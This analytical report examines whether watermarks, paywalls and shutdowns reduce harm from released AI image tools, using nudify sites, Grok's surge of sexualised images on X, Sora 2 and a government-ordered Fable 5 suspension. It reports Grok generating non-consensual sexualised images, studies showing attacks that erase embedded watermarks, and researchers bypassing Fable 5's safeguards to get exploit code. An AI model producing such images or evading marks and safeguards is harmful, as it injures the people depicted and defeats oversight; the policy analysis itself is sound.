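The number of victims matters most, and surveys give the closest estimate of it. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said someone had used AI to make intimate images of them without their consent. People can only report images they know about, so the true share may be higher.

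Surveys of young people about nude deepfakes give a wide range of figures, partly because they ask different things. According to *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools*, one in ten American minors knew of cases among friends and classmates. In Spain, one in five young people said that somebody had used AI to make naked images of them before they turned 18. In England, 13% of teenagers had "experienced" a nude deepfake, which could mean being in one, receiving one or seeing one. The American question measures awareness, and an entire school can know about a single case. One in ten minors could therefore know of a case even if there were very few victims, so the American and Spanish figures don't show that the two countries have different rates.

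Traffic data alone are not enough to estimate the number of victims, which also depends on how many visitors upload a photo, how many of those photos show someone who has not agreed, and how many different people each user targets. If one in 100 of the 40 million monthly visitors made images of two people without their consent, there would be 800,000 victims a month. If half of them made images of five, there would be 100 million.

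### Has anyone measured the misuse rate?

None of these counts gives p for a particular tool. Calculating a misuse rate requires knowing how many people used the tool and how many of them harmed someone with it. Traffic estimates give a rough number of users but not how many caused harm, and victim surveys don't identify the tool or the person who used it. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) notes that there is little research on the making of such images because most studies have concentrated on sharing.

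Steel's survey of American teenagers comes closest to measuring the share of misusers, because it covered both what respondents had made and what others had done to them. Of those surveyed, 36.3% said someone had made such an image of them without permission. This figure measures victims and cannot be used as the share of misusers, because one boy with an app can target every girl in his class. Boys reported making images of peers without permission more than girls did, but the article's text gives no overall percentage. Most use appeared to be occasional experimentation rather than habit.

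The sample is another reason for caution. Qualtrics, the survey company, showed the consent form to 9,098 parents, who could read all the questions first, and only 967 agreed. The study then discarded 264 of the 936 participants because they gave an age outside the target range, though Qualtrics had recruited them as teenagers. Parents who let a child answer such questions may differ from those who refuse, and it is hard to say in which direction that biases the results.

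Operators of hosted tools are best placed to measure p, since every photo passes through their servers and they could check a sample. A company with a general image editor might do this to test its safeguards, but the operator of a nudify site has little to gain from publishing the result.

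## Do watermarks make a released tool safer?

A watermark adds information to an image but does not stop a tool from making the image, so its protection depends on who looks for the mark and what they do when they find it. The mark barely changes the number of users. It may lower the misuse rate if some users fear that it will identify them, and it may reduce the harm from each image if viewers learn that the image is fake.

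### Visible marks, embedded marks and signed metadata

A visible watermark is a logo or word that warns anyone who looks at the image, without special software, but a person who wants to deceive can see it too. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe Google's watermarking system and cite 2017 research to argue that machine learning has made visible marks ineffective.

An embedded watermark is a hidden signal in the image itself that only a detector can read. In Google's system, one program makes changes too slight for people to notice, and another looks for them. The signal can also carry a short message, called a payload, which might show which model made the image. Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. To check that the marks were invisible, the team viewed original and marked images side by side and tried to pick out the marked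 ones. The goal was for their accuracy to be about the same as guessing.

Signed metadata is a statement attached to the image file, with facts such as whether AI made the image and when. The company signs it digitally with a secret key, which lets others check that nobody has altered it. Metadata can hold more detail than an embedded mark, according to ChannelNews' *AI Act*, an article in the French trade press. But because it is separate from the picture, it may be lost when someone converts or reposts the file, and Gowal and colleagues note that this often happens by accident.

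A visible mark is the most direct way to warn viewers, although a social media platform can also read hidden marks and add a label. Embedded marks and metadata are better for tracing an image to the tool that made it, but tracing it to a person is harder. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) advise that, for marking and detection, providers should not process information about the person who created the content. The operator of a hosted tool may still be able to identify that person from its account records, in which case the mark only helps investigators find out which operator to ask. Marks therefore probably deter few people who use a tool without an account, or one whose operator would ignore investigators' requests.

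### Who controls the marking step

A hosted tool can mark an image before it leaves the developer's server, so the user never has an unmarked version. Gowal and colleagues chose to add Google's mark after the image is complete, so that the same system works with all of Google's image models and the company can update it without changing them.

A downloadable tool adds the mark on the user's own machine, where the user can alter the program. People removed DeepNude's "fake" stamp this way, and copies without it were circulating within a week of the tool's withdrawal. A hidden mark is no safer if the program adds it as a separate step. Some developers build the mark into the image-generation process, which makes it harder to leave out, but anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can change them.

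Control over the server helps only if the operator wants to keep the watermarks. DeepNude and the Telegram bot that followed it both offered paying users a smaller mark or none. An operator can also stop marking images at any time, and outsiders may not notice if the mark was hidden.

### Fraud, false news and fake nudes

Some harms happen only if the viewer believes an image or video is real. Rachel Tobac, chief executive of the security company SocialProof Security, showed the news site 404 Media an AI-generated video of a child begging their parents for bail money. If the parents see a mark and understand it, they don't pay, so the mark prevents the whole harm. An embedded mark can do the same only if the parents' phone or messaging app checks for it and warns them in time.

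False news also depends mainly on people believing it. Tobac's examples included a video of a woman telling a reporter that her polling place had closed. A label on that video could stop some people from staying home on election day. It would do less to stop people who share the video because it suits their politics, whether or not they think it is real.

A fake nude of a known person can do most of its damage without deceiving anyone. If a boy sends classmates a fake nude of a girl in their year, they may all know how he made it, and a watermark reading "fake" would add nothing to what they know. She has still lost control over who sees her in a sexual image. The European Union's 2026 regulation describes such material as sexual violence and abuse, and lists harms to victims' dignity, autonomy and private life, none of which depend on viewers believing the picture is real.

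Under the European Commission's guidelines, too, a label should not influence the decision on whether content is illegal. The guidelines give the example of a labelled deepfake that someone reports as possible child sexual abuse material.

A watermark can still help the victim of a fake nude. If the image reaches her employer or relatives, a detectable mark would let her prove that it is fake. The mark could also show which tool made the image, which would help her complain to the operator or the police. These benefits come only after the image has spread, so they don't help someone whose fake image stays on the maker's phone, where nobody else checks it.

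A large visible mark can also protect people by spoiling the picture. If it covers the body, as the mark in DeepNude's free version may have done, it works more like a censor's bar than a warning. This is the only way DeepNude's marks could have done much for the women in the photos, and it would not have applied to images from the paid version.

### Everyday editing and deliberate attack

When people share images, apps compress and resize them, and users crop them and apply filters. Gowal and colleagues call a watermark robust if it survives changes like these, and secure if it also withstands attempts to remove or forge it.

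Researchers tested the robustness of a version of Google's system against other published watermarking methods. They set each detector to flag one unmarked image in 1,000 by mistake, then edited marked images in many ordinary ways and measured how often each detector missed the watermark. Google's version missed the fewest on average, and human raters also found the fewest visible flaws in its images.

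This is good evidence that embedded marks can withstand ordinary handling, but Google ran the comparison itself, using a version it offers to partners rather than the one on its own services. A mark can also survive well on average and still be erased by a common edit. Designers have to compromise too, because a stronger signal survives more editing but is easier to see, and a longer hidden message is harder to preserve.

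Gowal and colleagues claim much less for security. They write that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and that they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Several academic tests show how badly other embedded marks can do against a deliberate attack:

- *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (2025) tested three leading marks, StegaStamp, TrustMark and VINE. After the attack, recovery of the hidden message fell to nearly 0%, while the images looked unchanged.
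- *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) used images made from 100 text prompts, with and without a mark called Tree-Ring. In one comparison, the detector still found the mark in 18% of marked images after an attack called UnMarker, and in 56% after the paper's own attack.
- *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) tested UnMarker on two marks. The detector read an older mark, HiDDeN, perfectly before the attack and at close to its baseline level afterwards, which presumably means little better than guessing. StegaStamp lost much of its signal but left some traces.

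StegaStamp was almost unreadable in one of these tests and only weakened in another, so a mark's survival rate depends on the attack. *WAVES* (2024), an earlier benchmark, ran 26 attacks on three marks and found that no single attack was the most effective against all three. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, lists a unified benchmark as something researchers still need to create. None of the figures above is for Google's mark, the most widely used one discussed here.

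The test with the nearly 0% result also gave the attacker access to the watermarking system. A company can make such an attack harder by keeping its software private, and Google opened its verification service only to trusted testers. But most people who receive a suspicious image can't use a private detector.

Ordinary editing may also be starting to damage watermarks the way deliberate attacks do. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) summarises studies in which editing an image with AI severely reduced detection of its watermark. Somebody who uses an AI editor to tidy up a picture might therefore erase the mark without meaning to. If people routinely edit photos this way, a mark that passes today's robustness tests could do worse in practice.

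Removing a watermark takes skill, but this offers limited protection because one person who can do it could do it for many others, much as the "wizards" on the 4chan board fill requests.

### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025 with several of these safeguards. Each video carried a visible logo and signed metadata. The company also kept internal search tools that it said could trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy.

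Journalists tried three websites that offered to remove the Sora 2 logo, and all three did so within seconds, according to 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*. One AI-generated video, in which a woman on a train proposes to a stranger, had almost five million likes on TikTok and no watermark. According to Tobac, many commenters believed it was real. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated images, said the logo's removal was predictable because the same thing had happened within hours of earlier releases.

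OpenAI's search tools may be the most durable of its safeguards because they compare a suspicious video with the company's own records and don't depend on anything a user could remove from the file. Only the operator of a hosted tool can do this, since the developer of a downloadable tool never sees what people make with it.

Both experts still want companies to use watermarks. Tobac called a watermark "the bare minimum" for a company that wants to reduce the harm its tools cause, and expected signed metadata to keep working against less persistent users. She also wants social media companies to check videos as people upload them.

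The best argument for watermarks is that they cost a company little, work against people who don't bother to remove them, and let platforms check for them automatically. Some platforms already do this. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that Meta labels content on Facebook and Instagram when it detects standard signals. TikTok says it has tagged more than three billion videos, though that total includes videos whose creators disclosed the AI use themselves.

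Watermarks could also help with the shortage of data on misuse. Researchers who can detect a tool's watermark can search public forums for images that carry it and estimate how much abuse comes from that tool, which they can't do from visitor counts.

### How many fakes can a detector find?

A detector that looks for marks cannot find images from tools that don't add them. Suppose that 40% of circulating fakes come from tools that mark their output, and that 80% of those marks survive until someone checks. The share that a perfect detector finds is

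0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32

Suppose 40 of every 100 fakes come from tools that add watermarks, and 80% of those marks survive. A detector would find 32 of the fakes and miss the 8 that lost their marks and the 60 that never had one. Better marks alone would not help much, because even if every mark survived, the detector would find only 40. If the share from marking tools doubled to 80% and survival stayed the same, it would find 64. If the share stayed at 40% but survival fell to 18%, as in the UnMarker test on Tree-Ring, it would find about 7.

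Harmful fakes are probably less likely than fakes in general to come from tools that add watermarks. Someone planning a fraud can choose a tool that adds no watermark, and the operator of a nudify site has little reason to add one. Farid told 404 Media it was "just a matter of time" before somebody released a comparable video model without OpenAI's safeguards. If people who make harmful fakes switch to such a model, the detector will find fewer fakes even though watermarking works as well as before.

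Real detectors also make mistakes. Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 10,000 are fakes, and the detector wrongly flags one unmarked image in 1,000, the rate Gowal and colleagues used for their comparison. It finds 3,200 of the fakes and also flags about 990 genuine photos, so nearly a quarter of its flags are wrong. A stricter detector would flag fewer genuine photos but miss more marks.

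Finding no mark is weak evidence that an image is genuine. In the same example, 1% of the images were fake before the check, and about 0.7% of those with no detected mark are still fake. If people come to expect marks on everything AI makes, they may trust an unmarked fake more than they would have without watermarking. Somebody could also forge a mark on a genuine photo to make real evidence look fake. Gowal and colleagues count forgery among the threats a watermarking system must withstand.

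### The EU's marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. From 2 December 2026, the duty also applies to generators that were on the market before August, as the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

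A visible label alone is not enough, according to the Czech site Cnews.cz. A voluntary code of practice, signed by about 190 companies and organisations by the end of July, asks for both signed metadata and an embedded watermark. According to Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, it asks for both because no single technique meets the law's requirements that marks be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable.

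The European Commission interprets "robust" to include resistance to deliberate attacks, but only as far as is technically feasible, and providers need not use technology that does not exist yet. Given the test results, a company could probably comply by using a mark that a determined person can remove. The guidelines also want detectors to be publicly available and ideally to run on people's own devices. This would help the parents in the bail-money fraud, but it would also give attackers more access to the detector than Google's restricted service does.

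The duty to mark output applies to a complete image generator even if it is released under an open-source licence. A developer who publishes only a model, without a working system around it, has no such duty, though the Commission encourages these developers to build in marking. Whoever turns the model into an app and offers it to the public becomes the provider responsible for marking.

Private users have no duty to label what they make, and the Commission's examples include people who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. They may still face punishment under other laws. Systems intended to make fake nudes without consent are banned from 2 December, whether or not they mark their images.

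For a tool that people have already copied, the effect depends on who runs it. The operator of a hosted tool can change the server so that every new image carries a mark. The developer of a downloadable tool can add marking to the next version, but older copies keep working as before. Someone who modifies an old copy and offers it under their own name takes on the marking duty as a new provider, but authorities would have to identify that person to enforce it. The rules also don't require anyone to mark images made before 2 August 2026.

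## Does a paywall make a released tool safer?

A paywall limits some or all of a tool's functions to paying users. It acts earlier than a watermark because the price stops some people from making the image at all. Paywalls suit hosted tools, where a server can turn away accounts that haven't paid. On a downloadable tool, a paywall lasts only until someone cracks the program, as people did with DeepNude's $50 version.

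### Who leaves when a tool stops being free

A fee mostly puts off people who don't care much about a tool. Someone trying an image editor out of curiosity usually cares less than someone with a particular victim in mind. Suppose 100,000 people use a free editor and 2% of them misuse it. The company then introduces a fee that drives off 95% of the harmless users but only 60% of those who misuse it.

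| | Free | With the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless users | 98,000 | 4,900 |
| Misusers | 2,000 | 800 |
| All users | 100,000 | 5,700 |
| Misuse rate | 2% | 14% |

The number of misusers falls by 1,200, even though the misuse rate rises sevenfold. The number matters more than the rate to the people in the photos, but the rate affects the company's motives. The 5,700 subscribers pay a total of $45,600 a month at $8 each, and $6,400 of that comes from misusers. While the tool was free, banning a misuser saved the company some computing time. Now each ban loses it a subscription, and banning all the misusers would cut its income from the tool by a seventh.

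The harmless users also pay for the improvement. About 78 of them lose the tool for every misuser who leaves.

The number of fakes may fall much less than the number of misusers. Suppose the 1,200 misusers who left had each made one fake a month, and the 800 who stayed each make ten. Losing 60% of the misusers would then cut the monthly total by only 13%, from 9,200 to 8,000. Subscriptions also often come with higher usage limits. If the 800 used the extra allowance to make 15 fakes each, the total would rise to 12,000, more than when the tool was free.

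These figures are invented, and the result depends on how willing misusers are to pay. Schoolchildren may not have a payment card, and most of the use Steel found among American teenagers looked like occasional experimentation. If the fee drove off 99% of misusers instead of 60%, 20 would remain, and the misuse rate would fall to 0.4%.

### Names, bans and card companies

Paying users usually give the company a name, a billing address or at least a card number. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British organisation that investigates online abuse, argues that this makes misusers easier to hold accountable. Bans also become more effective, because having to provide billing details again makes it harder for a banned user to open a new account.

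Henry Ajder, who led the 2019 deepfake survey, was unconvinced. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), he said that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that identification helps only after someone has made the image. CIR concedes that some ways of paying reveal little about the payer, but thinks that even these would deter casual abusers.

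Knowing who paid helps only if the company looks for misuse and acts on it. Before any paywall existed, CIR used data from X to find at least a rough location for 16 of the 20 accounts that had asked Grok for the most abusive images. Locations on X can be unreliable, but the company has far more information than CIR did. It could have suspended the busiest accounts without collecting payment details.

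A paywall also gives payment companies some power over the tool, since they can refuse to process its sales. They have already pressured sites that host AI models. This threat is probably weaker against a large company, because cutting off its payments would affect many customers who have nothing to do with misuse of the tool.

### ElevenLabs and Midjourney

Two companies cited abuse when they limited free use in early 2023, but they meant different things by the word.

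ElevenLabs sells software that imitates a person's voice from a recording. In January 2023, soon after it opened a test version to the public, people on 4chan used it to make celebrities appear to say racist and violent things. The company said on Twitter that free, anonymous accounts had made almost all of the malicious audio, and it restricted voice cloning to paying customers, mainly as an identity check. The paywall was a sensible response if the company was right about who made the audio, but only the company could see the records behind that claim.

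Midjourney, an image generator, stopped its free trials in March 2023. Its founder, David Holz, cited "extraordinary demand and trial abuse". He told The Verge that people were abusing the trial by opening throwaway accounts to get free images while the company was short of computing power. Many readers assumed that the company was reacting to fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and of the Pope in a puffer jacket, which had just gone viral. Given Holz's explanation, the case is weak evidence that Midjourney thought a paywall would prevent harmful images.

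### The surge on X

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has its own account on X, the social network xAI also owns. Until January 2026, anyone could reply to somebody else's photo, tag the account and ask for an altered version, which the account then posted publicly. The feature was free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Grok's separate website had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since August 2025.

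Requests for Grok to undress women grew through December, and use rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, notes that users needed only simple requests, not any special skill.

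### Why the counts differ

Three counts of the sexualised images are in wide circulation.

- Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model looked for women and the other judged whether the image was sexual, and the journalists checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.
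- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the result as 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%. Applied to a total of 4.6 million, that makes about 3 million in 11 days.
- Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed everything she could collect from the account over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, which was 85% of the output.

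The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. The Times estimate covers only women, while CCDH also included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. CCDH's period was two days longer, but that added only about 200,000 images of any kind.

Oh's figure is harder to reconcile. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts the CCDH estimate to 190 a minute, or about 11,400 an hour. Oh's rate is lower even though she classed a larger share of images as sexual than either of the others, so she must have started from fewer images. Her figures imply about 7,900 images an hour in total, while 4.4 million over nine days is about 20,400 an hour.

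Oh's collection probably missed more than half of the posts, unless she picked a slow day. A slow day seems unlikely, since X's head of product announced on 6 January that engagement over four days had been the highest in the company's history. Research of this kind often misses posts. CIR collected only 1,641 requests in an hour on 7 January and said that X's limits on data access had forced it to search by keyword.

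The larger estimates of the surge are therefore probably closer to the truth. The CCDH figure of more than 23,000 images of children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. Even if the researchers judged every age correctly, sampling error could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

None of the counts measures consent. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, a short news summary. Some of the 3 million images may show invented people, or users who asked for pictures of themselves. Such images are probably a small share, because AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts tagging Grok were replies to someone else's post.

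Press reports also compared Oh's 6,700 an hour with 79 an hour on the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes. That comparison probably exaggerates Grok's share of the total, because outsiders can count only publicly shown images, and nudify sites deliver most of theirs privately.

### 9 January: payers only, in one place

Overnight on 8–9 January, the Grok account began telling people who asked for images that they needed a subscription. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* reports that the subscription cost $8 a month. When a Reuters reporter asked the account to put him in a bikini, it replied that only paying subscribers could use the feature.

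The paywall covered only replies from the Grok account. Gold noted in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation* that an editing button on X still worked for everyone. For *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*, Collier, Goggin and colleagues (2026) tested the Grok tab inside X and the separate app with photos of a consenting person. Both still put the person in more revealing clothing, and neither required payment. CIR found that the website did not even ask for a login.

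The free routes reduced both of the paywall's intended benefits. Curious users could switch to the app for free, and misusers could easily stay anonymous. Everyone on X could also see the images subscribers made, so a woman could still find a fake of herself under her own post.

X applied the restriction to Grok's public replies, where outsiders could count images and regulators had the most authority. The EU's Digital Services Act applies to X as a very large platform, but AI Forensics says the act did not cover Grok's own website and app. CIR describes a similar gap in Britain's Online Safety Act. X had more to gain from cleaning up the public replies than from limiting private use, though this doesn't prove that it chose them for legal reasons.

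### How much did the paywall reduce?

Collier and colleagues looked through the account's replies on the morning of 9 January and found that the "tide of sexualized images" had fallen dramatically. Conger and colleagues also report a significant reduction in images. Neither report includes a count for the following days.

AI Forensics has the closest thing to a before-and-after measure. Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had signed up, the total would have dropped by 78%.

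The mix of images also changed. Around half of the images posted between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire, in a sample of 20,000 that AI Forensics collected from about 8,500 users. By 13–14 January, that share had fallen below 10%. A paywall would not normally have this effect unless subscribers were much less interested in such images than other users. AI Forensics suspects that X had also limited content, and Collier and colleagues noticed on the first day that the account seemed to refuse sexualised pictures of identifiable people.

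A rough calculation can separate the effects of the paywall and the content limits. Of every 100 images made before the change, 53 showed people in minimal attire. If only the subscribers' 22 images remain, about 12 of them show people in minimal attire, and at most two do once the share falls below 10%. On these assumptions, the paywall removed about 41 of the original 53 and the content limits removed about ten more. But this split depends on counting the paywall first, since the content limits alone would have cut the 53 to fewer than ten while leaving the tool free for everyone.

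One count of sexualised images after the paywall comes from a weak source. *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, an unsigned news summary in The Gentle Light, attributes to Oh a figure of roughly 1,500 harmful images an hour, or about 60% of public output. That is 78% below her earlier 6,700, the same fall as the estimate from AI Forensics' data, though the match may be a coincidence. The 60% share also suggests that the content limits were not yet working when she counted, which conflicts with what Collier and colleagues saw on 9 January.

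In the same days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and the novelty was wearing off. Most of the requests to change women's clothes that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted up to April came before 12 January. That could be because the paywall worked or because the novelty wore off. The counts cover only the public account, and nobody outside xAI knows how many people moved to the free app.

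### The new rule, the full paywall and June

On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Five days earlier, the company had limited these images to paying subscribers. The new rule applied to premium subscribers too, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

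Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly stopped producing bikini pictures but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rule did not cover the separate app and website. AI Forensics could still make sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. It also analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, some of it apparently involving minors. Desmarais (2026) reported this as a sign that the restrictions had failed. The sample shows that the app was still producing such material, but not how common it was among all users.

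By 19 March, only subscribers could use Imagine, Grok's image and video generator, on the app and website as well. HunterMussel, a technology blog, says that free users used to get 15 to 20 generations per period and that the company did not announce the change. The company may have wanted to prevent abuse, save on computing costs or sell more subscriptions.

Reports of abuse continued in June. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes an Imagine video on X that showed Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, dancing in a bikini. The reports show that neither the paywall nor the content rule ended the abuse, but not whether there was less of it. Some of the material that Grok still hosted may date from before the full paywall, and there is no count from June to compare with January's.

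### "The monetisation of abuse"

The British government said on 9 January that X had turned a feature for making unlawful images into a premium service, and called the decision insulting to victims. Refuge, a British charity for women who experience domestic abuse, described the change as "the monetisation of abuse". St. Clair told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users, so the paywall had not affected them.

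CIR shared the worry about profit but thought a paywall could be part of the solution if the company combined it with effective safeguards. Refuge conceded that the restriction might slightly reduce volume and make abusers easier to trace, but said that tracing them offers little comfort when conviction rates for intimate image abuse are so low. St. Clair said that a company that relies on tracing leaves the victim to find and report the image and the police to pursue the person who made it.

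Refuge was probably too pessimistic about volume. The available figures are weak, but they suggest a large fall in public images, which benefited women whose photos would otherwise have been altered, whatever X's motive. The objection about profit is harder to answer. X could have blocked the requests for everyone on 9 January, as it did for the public account five days later. CIR found that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording, which would have made them easy to detect. By first restricting the requests to paying users, X reduced the harm but kept earning money from the people who caused the rest.

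A company can turn on a paywall within hours, whereas a filter takes time to build and test. The paywall could therefore have been a reasonable stopgap for those five days if X had applied it to every route into the tool.

A paywall alone is also unlikely to satisfy the EU's coming ban on systems that make intimate images without consent, because subscribers could still get the images. The European Parliament took up the ban in March, after the Grok surge, according to 444.hu.

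### Where the paywall is the business

Grok's subscribers were paying for a general chatbot, and most of them probably never used it to make nude images of anyone. A nudify service has few harmless customers to lose, so the trade-off in the earlier example barely applies. If 900 of its 1,000 users misuse the tool and a fee drives off half of them, there are 450 fewer misusers and almost nobody else loses anything worthwhile. By that measure, a nudify service is safer with a fee than without one.

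But operators set the fee to earn money, so they choose a price that people will pay and can offer a free version as an advertisement. The Telegram bot charged for images without a watermark, so paying users got fakes that were more useful for deception. The income then pays for servers and promotion, which bring in more users.

Relying on fees also makes an operator vulnerable. A nudify site that can't take payments has to find another way to pay for its servers or close, whereas X could give up its income from image generation and still have advertising and other subscriptions.

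## What can a developer still switch off after release?

After release, a developer can close its website, block accounts, shut down servers, refuse licence checks, end updates, delete the model file or the program's code, and cancel the legal permission to use the tool. Like a paywall, these steps can stop use only where the developer controls something that the user needs each time, such as a server, so their effect depends on how the developer released the tool.

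The table lists who loses the tool at each step if nobody has cracked or mirrored it. These are the best results a developer can hope for.

| What the developer turns off | Hosted tool | Downloadable tool | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | New users, and existing users with no other way in | New users | New users, if the weights are there |
| Accounts | Anyone whose account the developer closes | No one, unless the program needs a login | No one |
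| Server | Everyone | No one, unless the program needs it to run | No one |
| Licence check | Everyone | New users if the program checks once, everyone if it checks at each start | No one |
| Updates | No one | No one | No one |
| Model file | Everyone | New users | New users |
| Program code | Everyone | New users | New users who can't get or write other code |
| Legal licence | Users who obey it | Users who obey it | No one, if the licence is permissive |

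In a licence check, the program contacts the developer's server to confirm that the user may run it. If this happens every time the program starts, the developer can disable every copy by no longer approving requests. Copies already installed keep working if the check happens only during installation. DeepNude's cloud storage had the same limitation, because the program downloaded its model only once.

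An online check each time the program starts is the closest thing a downloadable tool has to an off switch, but the developer has to build it in before release. Honest customers then can't start the program without a connection, and they lose the use of it for good if the company closes. The check fails once somebody cracks the program.

If a developer stops sending updates, existing copies keep working at first, but they miss bug fixes and may fail years later when operating systems change. A new update can remove a function or disable the program on every machine that installs it, but users who hear what it does can refuse it. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that hosts its AI model can fix it for everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt the corrected version.

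### Fable 5: off for everyone within a day

Anthropic, an American AI company, released its language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, it received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

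The US government's order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". By the next day, Bloomberg reported that access had ended for all customers. Anthropic did not need their cooperation, because they had no copies of the models to keep running.

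The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) independently reported its return in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The reason for the order is less certain than its effect. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension withheld very little from attackers, who could have used another model. But this is the company's account of an order it opposed, and it says the government's letter did not detail the security concern.

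Anthropic could cut off all users at its servers within a day, but it knew too little about them to cut off only those the order covered. It could be more selective where it had a list of approved customers. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved them on 26 June, several days before the public regained access to Fable 5.

During the suspension, Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. Every user got the new classifier when the service returned, whether or not they wanted it.

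A developer that sells a hosted model through partners also has to shut off access through each partner's service, or arrange for the partners to do so. Customers could reach Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own site, and Anthropic restored access through each separately.

### Galactica: a demo closed, a model left available

In November 2022, Meta showed how quickly a developer can switch off a tool hosted on a server. It had put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific knowledge that invented references. Some named real authors but linked to papers that did not exist, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*. Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November, three days after announcing it.

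O'Brien and colleagues count Meta's withdrawal of the Galactica demo as a full market removal, but Meta described it as a pause and said its models were still available to researchers. According to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), researchers had to ask the company for access. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), however, say in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the model's code.

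Meta withdrew the Galactica website but kept distributing the model in another way. This may have been sensible, since casual visitors were more likely than researchers to mistake an invented reference for a real one. The case shows how quickly a company can close a server, but it is a poor example of a company withdrawing a model.

### What remains after the server closes

Closing a server does not affect what people have already made with the tool. Software that a customer wrote with Fable 5 in its first three days would still run during the suspension. If a hosted nudify tool closes, its users keep the images they saved, and the closure protects victims only from new images made with that tool.

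The operator's records can also outlast the service, and they may help victims. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A developer that shuts down a tool after abuse should therefore be cautious about deleting all its records, since they may be the only evidence of who did what.

A rival may also have used the tool's answers for distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The rival needs a large collection of the teacher's answers but not its weights, so it can continue training after the teacher goes offline. The student is an imperfect copy, and it would probably learn less from three days of answers than from a year of them, so an early withdrawal does limit this loss. Anthropic's accounts of the suspension do not mention anyone distilling Fable 5.

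A developer may not find out that a rival has distilled its model. Bengio and colleagues describe research into ways to tell whether one model was distilled from another, but even a reliable test would only identify the distilled model. The rival would still control whether to withdraw it.

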